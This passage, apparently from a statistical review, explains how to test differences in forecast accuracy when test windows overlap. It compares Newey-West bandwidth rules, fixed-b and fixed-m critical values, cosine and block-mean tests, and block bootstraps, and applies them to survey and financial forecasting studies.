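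Doubling the lag count, as Shi and colleagues did in their audit of sensor windows, removes nearly half of the shortfall. Reducing the false-positive rate to 6% for q = 4 would take about 15 lags. In a series of 60 windows, the sum of that many estimated autocovariances is very noisy, and normal critical values don't account for this noise.

### Rules based on sample size

Many programs and papers choose the number of lags from n alone. Two common formulas are

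$$K = \left\lfloor 4\left(\frac{n}{100}\right)^{2/9}\right\rfloor \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.75\,n^{1/3},$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. For 60 windows, both give about 3 lags. This happens to equal $K_0$ for q = 4, but the formulas give the same answer when the overlap spans 11 lags. As the table shows, a test with 3 lags then rejects a true null hypothesis 28% of the time. The first formula would not reach 11 lags until the forecaster had about 9,500 windows, and the second would need about 3,200.

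Lerch and colleagues describe another group's rule that uses even fewer lags. It sets J to the largest integer not above $n^{1/4}$ and gives lag j the weight 1 − j/J. For 60 windows, J is 2, so lag 1 gets half weight and lag 2 gets none. If q = 12, the resulting variance estimate is less than a sixth of the true variance.

A smaller step makes the mismatch worse. Halving S roughly doubles the number of windows and the number of lags over which they overlap, but it raises the first formula's value by only 17% and the second's by 26%. A forecaster who relies on such a rule and creates more overlapping windows from the same record will therefore get ever smaller p-values with hardly any new evidence.

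The rules have a sound basis in theory, but for weaker dependence. Too few lags leave out autocovariance and too many add noise, and with Bartlett weights the best compromise grows with the cube root of n. The multiplier depends on how strong the dependence is. In 1991 Donald Andrews proposed estimating it from the data by fitting a simple model in which correlation declines geometrically. If ρ is the correlation between neighbouring observations, the bandwidth for Bartlett weights is

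$$M = 1.1447\left[\frac{4\rho^2}{(1-\rho^2)^2}\,n\right]^{1/3}.$$

Setting ρ = 0.25 in Andrews's formula gives $0.75\,n^{1/3}$, so the second sample-size rule amounts to assuming a correlation of 0.25. Overlap produces much higher correlations. The triangular pattern implies ρ = 0.75 for q = 4 and ρ = 0.92 for q = 12. With 60 windows, the formula then gives bandwidths of about 10 and 23.

Such data-driven (plug-in) rules therefore respond to overlap and can choose more than $K_0$ lags. But they need an estimate of ρ, and the formula is very sensitive to it when ρ is high. If the true value is 0.92 and the sample gives 0.80, which can easily happen with 60 heavily overlapping windows, the bandwidth falls from 23 to 12. Harvey and colleagues tried Andrews's automatic selection with a different set of weights, and Bartlett weights with 2(h − 1) lags, in small samples. Neither did better than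 the best of their other methods. A forecaster who uses a plug-in rule can at least make sure that K is not below $K_0$.

### Three applications from 2026

*Test-Time Adaptation for Non-stationary Time Series* uses the first sample-size formula with two-sided p-values. The study compares ways of updating a trained model while it is in use, and its tests cover daily losses from forecasts of whether a price will rise or fall the next day. The test period, 2020 to 2025, has about 1,500 trading days, so the formula gives 7 lags. The forecasts look only one day ahead, so $K_0$ is 0 and the overlap requires none of these lags. The study also forecasts 96 hours ahead on another dataset, where $K_0$ would be 95 with a new forecast every hour. The formula would give far too few lags there, but the study reports no such tests for those forecasts.

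Lyu and Lee (2026), in *Scale or speed?*, set the bandwidth from the overlap. Every day they forecast whether stock-market volatility over the next 21 trading days would be low, medium or high. They tested differences in forecast scores with Bartlett weights and a bandwidth of 21. If 21 is M in the notation used here, then K = 20 = $K_0$. Giving a standard volatility model extra features that describe the shape of recent returns reduced its average score for the United States from 16.35 to 15.33, where lower is better. The improvement was significant after correction for six comparisons.

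With 21 years of daily forecasts, Lyu and Lee have about 250 separate months of data, so noise in the variance estimate is a minor concern. But the Bartlett weights still shrink the estimate as much as they would in a short sample. If the loss differences had triangular correlations, the variance estimate would be about a third too small and the t-statistic 22% too large. The actual error could be smaller or larger, because their score is not an average of daily losses. Repeating the tests with a bandwidth of 42 or 63 would show whether the error matters.

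Soriano, Tonellotto and Gotta (2026), in *Black-Mamba*, apply the h − 1 rule at much longer horizons of 96, 192, 336 and 720 steps. They use a one-sided Newey-West test to compare a model that updates itself after every observation with one that updates only when accumulated errors indicate a lasting change. On a dataset of daily exchange rates, the differences at the three shorter horizons were not significant. At 720 days, the continuously updated model had a mean absolute error 0.56% higher than the selective one (p = 0.039), which they call significant, and a mean squared error 1.8% higher (p = 0.056), which they call borderline.

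The p-value of 0.039 is fragile. It comes from a one-sided test in the direction of the observed difference, and a two-sided test would double it to 0.078. It also does not correct for the Bartlett shortfall. With 719 lags and triangular correlations, the variance estimate would be a third too small, and correcting this alone would raise the one-sided p-value to about 0.075.

The small amount of data is a more serious limitation. The exchange-rate dataset has about 7,600 days, and the test portion is 45% of it, or about 3,400 days. That yields thousands of overlapping windows but fewer than five separate stretches of 720 days. Soriano and colleagues include the right range of lags for the overlap, but no choice of K can give a precise variance estimate from so few independent stretches. They also use normal critical values, which make no allowance for the error in that estimate.

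## Using a wider bandwidth with larger critical values

The critical value of 1.96 would be correct if the forecaster knew the long-run variance V, but the estimate $\hat V$ varies from sample to sample. When $\hat V$ is too small, the statistic is too large in absolute value, so extreme values are more common than the normal distribution implies. Student's t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom corrects for this when observations are independent. Here the correction is too small, because an estimate that adds up many autocovariances is much noisier than an ordinary sample variance.

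It makes sense to choose a wide bandwidth M, which reduces the bias in $\hat V$ from leaving out or down-weighting autocovariances, and to allow for the extra noise with a larger critical value. The noise is easier to allow for than the bias because it depends mainly on n and M, which the forecaster knows, while the bias depends on the unknown strength of the autocovariances.

### Fixed-b critical values

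In the traditional theory, M grows more slowly than n, so the noise in the estimate disappears and 1.96 is correct in the limit. Kiefer and Vogelsang (2005) instead hold the ratio b = M/n constant as n grows, so econometricians call their theory "fixed-b".

The Newey-West estimate averages the squared sums of the deviations inside the sliding frame described earlier, which covers M consecutive places. If M is always 16% of n, only about six frames fit side by side in a record of any length, so the estimate stays random no matter how large n becomes. The ratio of the estimate to V has a limiting distribution that depends on b and the type of weights but not on the autocovariances, so the same critical values apply to any weakly dependent series.

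For Bartlett weights, Kiefer and Vogelsang's critical values follow these formulas, which Coroneo and Iacone (2020), in *Comparing predictive accuracy in small samples using fixed-smoothing asymptotics*, apply to forecast comparisons:

$$c_{0.95}(b) = 1.6449 + 2.1859\,b + 0.3142\,b^2 - 0.3427\,b^3,$$

$$c_{0.975}(b) = 1.9600 + 2.9694\,b + 0.4160\,b^2 - 0.5324\,b^3.$$

The 0.975 quantile is the critical value for a two-sided test at the 5% level. The 0.95 quantile is for a one-sided test at 5% or a two-sided test at 10%. For example, with 75 windows and M = 12, b is 0.16 and

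$$c_{0.975}(0.16) = 1.9600 + 0.4751 + 0.0106 - 0.0022 = 2.44 .$$

The corresponding 0.95 quantile is 2.00 instead of the normal 1.64. As b approaches zero, the critical values approach the normal ones. At b = 1, where the bandwidth equals the number of windows, the two-sided critical value is 4.81. The formula for the test statistic does not change.

A rough calculation shows where the 2.44 comes from. John Tukey's approximation treats a Bartlett estimate as a variance estimate with 1.5/b degrees of freedom, here about 9.4. The t distribution then gives a critical value of 2.25. The Bartlett estimate also averages only about $1 - b + b^2/3$ = 0.85 times the true value, because it uses deviations from $\bar d$ instead of from the true mean. Dividing 2.25 by √0.85 gives 2.44. Comparing the same statistic with 1.96 would reject a true null hypothesis about 10% of the time, even if the loss differences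 were independent.

Fixed-b critical values do not correct for the Bartlett shortfall, the part of the overlap correlation that the declining weights remove. They are derived in a limit where M is so large that the shortfall vanishes, but in a real sample it remains. With q = 12, for example, the shortfall inflates the statistic by 22% when M = 12 and by 9% when M = 24. But with 75 windows, doubling M in this way also raises the critical value from 2.44 to 2.94.

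### How wide the bandwidth should be

Kiefer and Vogelsang's theory supplies a critical value for any bandwidth but does not choose one. A wider bandwidth brings the size closer to 5% but reduces power. Lazarus, Lewis and colleagues (2018), in *HAR Inference*, whose title refers to inference that is robust to heteroskedasticity and autocorrelation, turned this trade-off into a rule:

$$M = 1.3\sqrt{n}, \text{ rounded up.}$$

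This gives a bandwidth of 12 for 75 windows and 19 for 200. The sample-size rule $0.75\,n^{1/3}$, also rounded up, gives 5 for 200 windows.

Lazarus and colleagues measured size distortion and power loss to derive the rule. Size distortion is the rate at which the test rejects a true null hypothesis, minus 5%. Power loss is the largest gap in power between the test and an ideal test that knows V, when critical values are adjusted so that both tests reject a true null hypothesis equally often. For 200 observations from a series in which neighbouring values have a correlation of 0.7, the $0.75\,n^{1/3}$ rule with normal critical values rejected a true null hypothesis nearly 14% of the time and had a power loss of only 3 percentage points. Setting M equal to n kept the rejection rate much closer to 5% but increased the power loss to 23 points.

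They then chose the bandwidth that minimizes

$$0.9\,(\text{size distortion})^2 + 0.1\,(\text{power loss})^2 .$$

The rule is a reasonable default, but its constant of 1.3 depends on a preference for controlling false positives (the weight of 0.9) and a guess about the strength of the dependence (the correlation of 0.7). With equal weights on size distortion and power loss, the constant would be 0.75, and with a correlation of 0.9 it would be 2.42.

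The constant 1.3 rests on a guess about autocorrelation, which can be compared with the correlation that overlap creates. The Bartlett bias depends on the sum of the autocovariances over positive and negative lags, each multiplied by its absolute lag and divided by V. This sum is 2.75 for the series that Lazarus and colleagues assumed. For the triangular correlations of overlapping windows, it is (q² − 1)/(3q), which equals 1.25 for q = 4 and 3.97 for q = 12, and matches 2.75 when q is slightly above 8. The best bandwidth is proportional to the square root of the sum, so the constant would be about 0.9 for q = 4 and 1.6 for q = 12. A constant of 1.3 is therefore cautious for moderate overlap and somewhat too small for heavy overlap.

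Like the narrower sample-size rules, this one uses only n, so it can omit lags up to $K_0$, the last lag at which windows overlap. With 75 windows, M = 12 includes lags up to 11, which is just enough for q = 12. If q were 20, the rule would omit eight lags at which windows overlap. The forecaster should then raise M to at least $K_0$ + 1 and use the critical value for the new b.

Lazarus and colleagues tested their rule on simulated data with the statistical properties of 207 US macroeconomic series, each 200 quarters long. One exercise tested the mean of each series, which is the same problem as testing an average loss difference. For 95% of the series, the wide bandwidth with fixed-b critical values rejected a true null hypothesis at most 8% of the time, compared with 16% for the narrow bandwidth, $0.75\,n^{1/3}$, with normal critical values. Again for 95% of the series, the wide bandwidth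 lost at most 8 percentage points of power and the narrow one at most 3.

### Variance estimates that lead to a t distribution

Lazarus and colleagues also recommend a different variance estimate, the equal-weighted cosine estimator, which allows the forecaster to use ordinary t tables. It multiplies the loss differences by slow cosine waves and averages the squares of the resulting sums:

$$\hat\lambda_j = \sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i\cos\!\left[\frac{\pi j\,(i-\tfrac12)}{n}\right], \qquad \hat V_{cos} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{j=1}^{B}\hat\lambda_j^2 .$$

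The first wave falls from 1 to −1 over the record, so $\hat\lambda_1$ compares early windows with late ones. The second wave compares the two ends with the middle, and later waves make finer comparisons. Because each wave changes slowly, neighbouring windows get almost the same weight, and nearly all of their covariance enters the variance of $\hat\lambda_j$. Each $\hat\lambda_j^2$ therefore approximately estimates V. Each wave also sums to zero, so the mean of d drops out and the estimate avoids the downward bias that comes from using $\bar d$.

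The B sums are approximately normal and independent, so the average of their squares behaves like a sample variance with B degrees of freedom. The test statistic then approximately follows a t distribution with B degrees of freedom. Lazarus and colleagues' recommended number of waves comes from the same trade-off between size and power:

$$B = 0.4\,n^{2/3}, \text{ rounded down.}$$

For 75 windows B is 7, and the two-sided critical value is 2.36. A smaller B keeps only the slowest waves, which reduces the bias but makes the estimate noisier, as a larger M does.

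At moderate overlap, the cosine estimate is less biased than the Bartlett estimate. For 75 windows and triangular correlations with q = 4, the cosine estimate is about 4% too small on average, and the Bartlett estimate with M = 12 is 10% too small. With q = 12, both are about a third too small, because the faster waves change noticeably within the span of the overlap. In the simulations of 207 macroeconomic series, the cosine test rejected at most 6% of the time for 95% of the series, slightly better than the Bartlett test, and had the same power loss. Lazarus and colleagues consider the choice between the two largely a matter of convenience.

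Coroneo and Iacone use a similar method, which averages the first m values of the periodogram. Each value measures how strongly the differences follow a wave that completes a whole number of cycles over the record. Each combines two squares, one from a sine and one from a cosine, so the statistic has a t distribution with 2m degrees of freedom. They set m to $n^{1/3}$, rounded down. The theory is called fixed-m because it holds m constant as n grows. The term "fixed-smoothing" covers both fixed-m and fixed-b.

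These tests are easy to run. The R package ForeComp includes all of them, and the Stata command *harreg*, announced in *New package on SSC*, uses the cosine estimator by default. Sun, in *Comments on "HAR Inference"*, agrees that the newer tests are more accurate than the classical ones and as easy to use, but says they have influenced practice less than they should have.

### Simulations with 40 forecasts

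An early version of the work on forecast comparisons separates the effect of the critical values from the effect of the bandwidth. Coroneo and Iacone (2015), in *Comparing predictive accuracy in small samples*, simulated 10,000 pairs of equally accurate forecasts for each design. The forecast errors were moving averages, which means that they were correlated up to a known lag and not beyond it. The table shows how often each test rejected the true null hypothesis at the 5% level, with 40 forecasts:

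| Variance estimate | Critical value | Errors correlated to lag 1 | To lag 3 | To lag 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | Normal | 7.7% | 12.4% | 19.6% |
| Bartlett, M = 3 | Normal | 8.5% | 9.6% | 9.7% |
| Bartlett, M = 3 | Fixed-b | 5.6% | 6.0% | 6.1% |
| Bartlett, M = 6 | Fixed-b | 5.0% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| Periodogram, m = 3 | Fixed-m | 4.5% | 4.1% | 4.3% |

The second and third rows use the same statistic, so the fall from 9.7% to 6.1% comes entirely from replacing the normal critical value with the fixed-b one. Widening the bandwidth to 6 removes the rest of the excess. The equal-weight test does worst at longer lags, even though the simulation satisfies its assumption that dependence stops at a known lag. With 120 forecasts and correlation to lag 5, the equal-weight test rejected 8.6% of the time, while the fixed-b test with M = √n rejected 5.2%.

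In their 2020 study, Coroneo and Iacone used a more realistic design, in which one of the forecasts came from an estimated model. They compared one-step-ahead forecasts from a regression, with a coefficient re-estimated on the latest 50 or 150 observations, with a forecast of zero. They chose the coefficients so that both methods had the same expected loss, and raised the autocorrelation of the series' random shocks from 0 to 0.8. At one step ahead the h − 1 rule includes no lags, so the standard test used the ordinary variance. Its size grew with the autocorrelation and reached 13% with 120 forecasts. The size of the fixed-b and fixed-m tests stayed close to 5% throughout, with both 40 and 120 forecasts. With 120 forecasts and no autocorrelation, these tests lost very little power.

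### Survey forecasts that lose their significance

Coroneo and Iacone then applied the tests to the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's quarterly Survey of Professional Forecasters. They compared the survey's median forecasts of output growth, inflation, unemployment and the three-month Treasury bill rate with forecasts of no change. The forecasts covered the current quarter and the next four, from 1987 to 2016. They tested the whole period (120 quarters) and each decade (40 quarters) separately.

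Counting the results in their tables at the 5% level gives the following totals:

| Period | Number of tests | Equal weights, normal values | Fixed-b | Fixed-m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole period, 120 quarters | 20 | 16 | 13 | 9 |
| Separate decades, 40 quarters each | 60 | 27 | 13 | 10 |

In the separate decades, more than half of the results that were significant with the standard statistics no longer are. The Treasury bill rate from 1997 to 2006 is the clearest case. The standard statistics for the current quarter and the next two were 3.02, 2.46 and 2.10, all significant at the 5% level. With M = 6, the fixed-b statistics were 2.18, 2.34 and 2.28, below the critical value of 2.41. The fixed-m statistics were 1.82, 1.93 and 1.87, not significant even at the 10% level. Two quarters ahead, the fixed-b statistic was larger than the standard one, so it was insignificant only because the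 critical value was larger.

The survey's forecasts of the Treasury bill rate from 1987 to 1996 remained significantly better than the no-change forecast at all five horizons under the fixed-b test, and at four of the five under the fixed-m test. Far fewer results remained significant in a comparison that used the European Central Bank's own survey and had only 44 observations. The one-year forecast of euro-area growth was significantly better than no change at the 5% level under the standard test, but not even at the 10% level under either fixed-smoothing test.

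Coroneo and Iacone conclude that the surveys' apparent predictive ability was partly spurious. This is likely, since the standard test rejects too often in simulations with samples of this size. But the real data do not show which of the results that lost significance were false positives. In some of these cases the survey may have been more accurate, but 40 quarters were too few for a test of the correct size to detect it. The Treasury bill rate result over the whole period remains significant up to three quarters ahead under every test, which is consistent with this explanation.

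### The wide bandwidth and the larger critical value must go together

*ForeComp* reports a larger set of simulations by Minchul Shin and Nathan Schor, who wrote the package. The simulations follow a design from McCracken (2019), *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, in which one method always forecasts zero and the other forecasts the average of the latest R observations. The series has a small positive mean, so a forecast of zero is slightly too low on average, but estimating the mean from only R observations introduces error of its own. The first version of the design sets the mean so that the two methods have equal expected losses.

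Successive averages share all but one of their R observations, and McCracken shows that this can correlate the loss differences up to lag R − 1, even when the forecasts look only one step ahead. Shin and Schor set R to 25, 75, 125 and 175 and ran 5,000 simulations for each combination of settings. The table gives their results for forecasts 12 steps ahead, averaged over R:

| Variance estimate | Critical value | False positives, n = 75 | Size-corrected power, n = 75 | False positives, n = 1,000 | Size-corrected power, n = 1,000 |
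|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, 11 lags | Normal | 16.0% | 6.6% | 4.0% | 60.6% |
| Newey-West, narrow | Normal | 12.7% | 7.6% | 5.5% | 62.8% |
| Newey-West, wide | Normal | 11.8% | 6.8% | 5.0% | 62.7% |
| Newey-West, wide | Fixed-b | 5.2% | 6.8% | 3.8% | 62.7% |
| Cosine | t with B degrees of freedom | 4.5% | 6.2% | 3.6% | 63.0% |

With 75 forecasts, the narrow bandwidth is 4 and the wide one is 12. Widening the bandwidth without changing the critical value reduces false positives only from 12.7% to 11.8%. For forecasts one step ahead, it raises them from 5.9% to 9.9%, because the extra noise matters more than the reduction in bias. With the fixed-b critical value, the wide-bandwidth test has a false positive rate of 4.4% at one step and 5.2% at 12 steps. The Harvey-Leybourne-Newbold correction reduces the equal-weight test's rate at 12 steps only from 16.0% to 10.8%.

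To compare power fairly, Shin and Schor first found the critical value that would give each test a size of exactly 5% in the simulations. They made the null hypothesis false by averaging only the latest 25 observations in series designed for 75, 125 or 175, and counted how often each test rejected it. The two versions of the wide bandwidth have the same size-corrected power because they use the same test statistic.

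Shin and Schor conclude that fixed-smoothing tests control size without a meaningful loss of power. The results for 1,000 forecasts support this well. At 75 forecasts and 12 steps, the tests have hardly any power to lose, since they all detect the difference about 7% of the time, only slightly more often than they would reject a true null hypothesis. The evidence at one step ahead is more useful, although power is still low, at 12.7% for the wide bandwidth, 10.4% for the narrow one and 8.6% for equal weights. In McCracken's simulations, which used a narrow bandwidth, power was also generally below 20% in all but the largest samples.

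### An example in which the bandwidth decides the result

*ForeComp* illustrates the tests with one of the comparisons from the Survey of Professional Forecasters: output growth in the current quarter, over the 40 quarters from 2007 to 2016. A positive statistic favours the survey over the no-change forecast. The critical values in the table are for a two-sided test at the 5% level:

| Test | Statistic | Critical value | Rejects equal accuracy |
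|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, no lags | 2.79 | 1.96 | Yes |
| Equal weights, Harvey-Leybourne-Newbold correction | 2.76 | 2.02 | Yes |
| Newey-West, M = 4 | 2.24 | 1.96 | Yes |
| Newey-West, M = 9 | 2.26 | 2.64 | No |
| Cosine, B = 4 | 1.83 | 2.78 | No |
| Periodogram, m = 3 | 1.98 | 2.45 | No |

A test on block means also does not reject. The two Newey-West statistics are almost identical, so the tests give different results because their critical values differ. With M = 4, the fixed-b critical value would be 2.26, just above the statistic of 2.24. With M = 9, the result is still significant at the 10% level, where the critical value is 2.15. The survey may well have beaten the no-change forecast in this decade, but the evidence is weaker than the standard tests suggest.

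The package also plots how such a result depends on the bandwidth. It subtracts the mean from the loss differences, fits a standard time-series model to them, and simulates many series from the model under the null hypothesis. For each bandwidth, the simulations give the size distortion of the fixed-b test and its largest loss of power compared with a test that uses the true V. The plot has these two quantities on its axes and one point per bandwidth. A cross means the test rejects equal accuracy in the actual data at that bandwidth, and a circle means it does not.

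In the output-growth example, crosses appear only at bandwidths 1 to 3, where the risk of false positives is greatest, so these rejections deserve little weight. Two plots for unemployment four quarters ahead are more decisive. From 1997 to 2006, the test rejects only at M = 1, which ignores autocorrelation. From 1987 to 1996, it rejects at every bandwidth tried, so the choice of bandwidth does not affect the conclusion.

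The plot is most useful for checking a bandwidth that the forecaster chose beforehand. Shin and Schor suggest also using it to move to a smaller M for more power or a larger one for better control of size. But it also shows which bandwidths give a significant result, so a forecaster who consults it before choosing can easily pick a favourable one. The plot's estimates of size and power are also uncertain, because a time-series model fitted to 40 differences may give a poor estimate of their persistence.

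### Costs and limits

The main drawback is low power when there are few windows. With 20 windows, the recommended Bartlett bandwidth is 6 and the critical value is 2.87. The cosine rule gives only two waves, and the critical value with two degrees of freedom is 4.30. At this sample size, the cosine test has little chance of detecting even a large advantage, so the Bartlett version is better. If the 20 windows also overlap by 75%, they cover little more data than five separate windows, and changing the critical value can't compensate for the lack of data.

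The tests' size can differ from 5% even in large samples. In the simulations with long dependence and 1,000 forecasts, the fixed-b test was slightly conservative, rejecting about 4% of the time. In Shin and Schor's second design, the loss differences are correlated only up to lag h − 1, so the equal-weight test includes exactly the right lags. With 1,000 one-step-ahead forecasts in that design, the fixed-b test rejected 6.8% of the time and the cosine test 6.4%, compared with 4.9% for equal weights. The h − 1 rule can therefore be more accurate when the record is long and the forecaster has good reason to believe that dependence stops at a known lag. But with 75 forecasts 12 steps ahead in the same design, the equal-weight test rejected 15.5% of the time and the fixed-b test 4.8%.

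These tests are less reliable when the loss differences are very persistent. Lazarus and colleagues designed their rules for series no more persistent than one in which the correlation between neighbouring values is 0.7 and declines geometrically at longer lags. If one forecasting method stays ahead for years at a time, both the wide-bandwidth and cosine estimates can miss much of the variance, and the larger critical values do not correct for this.

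## Avoiding the variance estimate: spaced windows, block means and resampling

Every test described so far divides the average difference by an estimate based on the long-run variance, which requires a bandwidth or a similar setting. This estimate is unreliable in short series. Nikolopoulos (2026), in *Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning*, warns that HAC t-statistics tend to reject too often in walk-forward periods as short as 252 trading days, even with a rule-of-thumb bandwidth. Forecasters can avoid the bandwidth by spacing the windows apart, averaging the differences within a few long blocks, or resampling them. They still have to judge how far apart two windows must be to count as independent.

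### Spacing the windows

If S is at least L, no two test windows share a period. $K_0$ is then 0, and the forecaster can run an ordinary t-test with n − 1 degrees of freedom. If the existing windows overlap with q = 4, the forecaster can remove the overlap by keeping every fourth window.

If each method makes only one forecast for each period, keeping every qth window loses almost no information. In the earlier example, 40 windows with q = 4 carried as much information as 10.3 independent ones, and keeping every fourth leaves 10. The critical value rises to 2.26 because the record held only about ten independent windows' worth of evidence even before any windows were dropped.

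Spacing out the windows loses more precision when each origin has new forecasts. In the earlier example, 100 partly new windows gave about as much information as 40 independent ones, so keeping only 25 of the 100 raises the standard error by about 26%.

Long windows also leave few observations. *A Three-Variable Benchmark for Post-GFC Covered Interest Parity Deviations* (2026), a study of pricing gaps in currency markets, averages its data over separate blocks of trading days. Using 63-day blocks reduces its 419,715 observations to 6,505. Each of the 98 series then has only about four observations a year, and the study finds that year-by-year results for single series become noisy.

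Forecast scores can be correlated even when their test windows do not overlap. In an example from the documentation of the Python package *corrscore* (Nguyen, 2026), the correlations between four simulated assets are forecast from the latest 60 days and scored on the next 10, and the process repeats every 10 days. Successive forecasts share 50 of their 60 days of data, so an error in one tends to recur in the next. Nguyen warns that a plain t-test understates the variance even when scored periods are only adjacent. The "zero overlap" that the package advertises means that the scored days come after the data used for the forecast, and does not refer to overlap between test windows.

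Another reason is that the per-period differences may be autocorrelated, as they often are in comparisons with a naive baseline. Coroneo and Iacone add that this can happen when a forecast is optimal for a different loss function from the one in the test. Longer windows reduce the problem because only the periods near a boundary are closely related to the next window. If neighbouring periods have a correlation of 0.7 that declines geometrically with distance, the correlation between adjacent windows is 0.35 when they are 5 periods long and 0.08 when they are 20.

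The result can also depend on where the first window starts. With q = 4, there are four ways to keep every fourth window. Even if all four give nearly the same average difference, their standard errors differ. With ten windows and independent, normally distributed periods, two starting points half a window apart typically give standard errors that differ by about 20%. The t-statistics could then be 2.5 and 2.1, on either side of the critical value. The forecaster should fix the starting point before seeing any losses, or report the results for every starting point.

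### Averaging within a few long blocks

A test that Ibragimov and Müller published in 2010 keeps all the windows, including overlapping ones, but treats only a few long stretches as independent. The forecaster cuts the series of loss differences into G consecutive blocks of nearly equal length, averages each block, and runs a t-test on the G block means:

$$t = \frac{\bar m}{s_m/\sqrt{G}} ,$$

where $\bar m$ is the average of the block means and $s_m$ is their standard deviation. The critical value comes from the t distribution with G − 1 degrees of freedom.

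The test requires the block means to be approximately independent and normal. Overlap correlates neighbouring block means only through the windows near their shared boundary, so the correlation is small when blocks are long. Suppose 80 windows have the triangular correlations derived earlier. With four blocks of 20, adjacent block means have a correlation of 0.03 for q = 4 and 0.12 for q = 12. With ten blocks of 8, the correlation for q = 12 is 0.44, and the test would reject far too often. Ibragimov and Müller show in *t−statistic based correlation and heterogeneity robust inference* that a little correlation does limited harm. With four blocks of equal variance, the false-positive rate exceeds 7.5% only when the correlation between neighbours is above 0.18.

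The block means do not need equal variances. Ibragimov and Müller rely on a theorem of Bakirov and Székely, which shows that unequal variances can only lower the false-positive rate of a two-sided t-test at the 5% level. In the extreme case, one block mean is so large that the others are negligible. It then raises the numerator and denominator of the t-statistic together, which keeps the statistic close to 1 or −1, far from any critical value. The test can therefore be used on a record that includes both calm years and a financial crisis, whereas fixed-b theory assumes that the variance does not drift like this. For a one-sided test at the 5% level, the guarantee holds only for up to 14 blocks.

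The disadvantage is low power when there are few blocks. Ibragimov and Müller compared the test with one that uses the true variance. When the block means have equal variances, the largest loss of power is 32 percentage points with 4 blocks, 13 with 8 and 5.8 with 16.

The simulations in *ForeComp* include this test. The table shows results for the design in which the loss differences can stay correlated over many lags, with the fixed-b test for comparison:

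| Steps ahead | Test | False positives, n = 75 | Size-corrected power, n = 75 | False positives, n = 1,000 | Size-corrected power, n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 blocks | 5.1% | 8.5% | 5.2% | 19.4% |
| 1 | 5 blocks | 5.5% | 12.4% | 6.7% | 56.8% |
| 1 | 10 blocks | 5.2% | 11.9% | 6.1% | 70.9% |
| 1 | Fixed-b | 4.4% | 12.7% | 4.0% | 80.6% |
| 12 | 2 blocks | 4.6% | 5.4% | 4.8% | 13.3% |
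| 12 | 5 blocks | 4.5% | 6.6% | 5.7% | 33.9% |
| 12 | 10 blocks | 6.2% | 7.0% | 5.3% | 49.3% |
| 12 | Fixed-b | 5.2% | 6.8% | 3.8% | 62.7% |

With 75 forecasts, a test using five blocks performs about as well as the fixed-b test, although both have low power. With 1,000 forecasts, the fixed-b test is clearly more powerful.

The package uses two blocks by default, which is a poor choice at any sample size. With two blocks, the t-statistic is the sum of the block means divided by the absolute difference between them, and the critical value is 12.7. The test rejects only if both means have the same sign and the larger is at most 1.17 times the smaller. A model that beats the baseline by 1.0 in the first half of the record and by 1.3 in the second therefore does not pass.

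In ForeComp's second design, where the loss differences are correlated only up to lag h − 1, the test rejects too often in the large sample. With 1,000 one-step-ahead forecasts, the false-positive rate is 9.6% with five blocks and 9.2% with ten. The cause is probably skewness. It cannot be correlation between blocks, because these loss differences have no autocorrelation. Each loss difference is twice the product of a new random shock and the rolling average of past values. A run of shocks in one direction moves the average the same way, which makes these products large and positive. As a result, a few blocks have large positive means and many have slightly negative ones, whereas the test assumes that block means are normally distributed.

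The test also requires a fairly steady advantage. If a model has the same advantage in three of five blocks and none in the other two, the t-statistic approaches 2.45 as the blocks get longer. This is below the critical value of 2.78, so the result never becomes significant. If the model has that advantage in four of the five blocks, the t-statistic approaches 4. In the earlier example of US output growth, five blocks of eight quarters gave a statistic of 2.15, so the survey's advantage was not significant.

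Ibragimov and Müller prove that a forecaster cannot safely use the data to choose G. Any procedure that gains power by using more blocks when the data look well behaved must reject a true null hypothesis too often for some other series that satisfies the original assumptions. The forecaster should therefore choose G in advance, making each block several times as long as the range of the overlap.

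### Resampling blocks

A bootstrap estimates how much a statistic varies by recalculating it on many artificial samples drawn from the data. A block bootstrap draws runs of consecutive loss differences and joins them end to end, because drawing single differences at random would destroy their correlation. In the moving-block version, every block has the same length ℓ and can start at any position that leaves room for a full block, so differences near the ends of the record appear in fewer blocks. The circular version corrects this by joining the end of the record to its beginning. The stationary bootstrap, which Politis and Romano introduced in 1994, also makes the block length random.

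Block length acts as a bandwidth. In a resampled series, a fraction 1 − j/ℓ of the pairs of differences j places apart come from the same block, spaced as they were in the record. The rest come from separately drawn blocks and are independent. The variance of the resampled averages is therefore the Newey-West estimate with M = ℓ, apart from small effects at the ends of the record. It has the same Bartlett shortfall, so blocks must be much longer than the overlap. For q = 4, the 15 lags suggested earlier correspond to blocks of 16 windows, but a record of 75 windows holds fewer than five such blocks.

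Coroneo and Iacone used the bootstrap to find critical values for the Diebold-Mariano statistic, so their version does not avoid the variance estimate. They proceeded as follows:

1. Draw block lengths at random between 1 and twice $n^{1/4}$, with $n^{1/4}$ rounded down first. This gives lengths of 1 to 4 for 40 forecasts and 1 to 6 for 120.
2. Draw a random starting point for each block, treating the record as a circle, and join blocks until the new series has n values.
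3. Subtract the original average $\bar d$ from the new average, so that the null hypothesis holds in the artificial data, and divide by a standard error calculated in the same way as for the real data.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and use the 95th percentile of the absolute values as the critical value.

In their simulation, the bootstrap test had the correct size at every level of autocorrelation they tried, with both 40 and 120 forecasts. The same statistic with normal critical values rejected too often, especially with 40 forecasts. The bootstrap test had similar power to the fixed-smoothing tests.

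This is good evidence for one-step-ahead forecasts, but heavy overlap is a harder case. With 120 forecasts, the uncorrected test's highest false-positive rate was 13%, which corresponds to a long-run variance about 1.7 times the ordinary variance. An overlap of 75% can raise that ratio to 4. Blocks of 1 to 4 windows would also break up much of the correlation that such overlap creates.

When the right block length is uncertain, Nguyen recommends trying several and suggests reporting the largest p-value, which prevents the forecaster from choosing a favourable length. This helps only if some of the blocks are much longer than the overlap.

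### A disagreement over convertible bonds

Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026) report both HAC tests and bootstrap intervals in *Cross-Bond Panel Learning for Next-Day Price Forecasting of Chinese Convertible Bonds*. They forecast the next day's prices of bonds that investors can exchange for shares, and compared neural networks with a random walk, which forecasts no change. They retrained the networks for each of three separate half-year test windows.

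Their HAC test, with five lags, applies to the average difference in squared error. Their bootstrap draws circular blocks of ten trading days, keeping all the bonds for a day together, and recalculates the proportional reduction in squared error:

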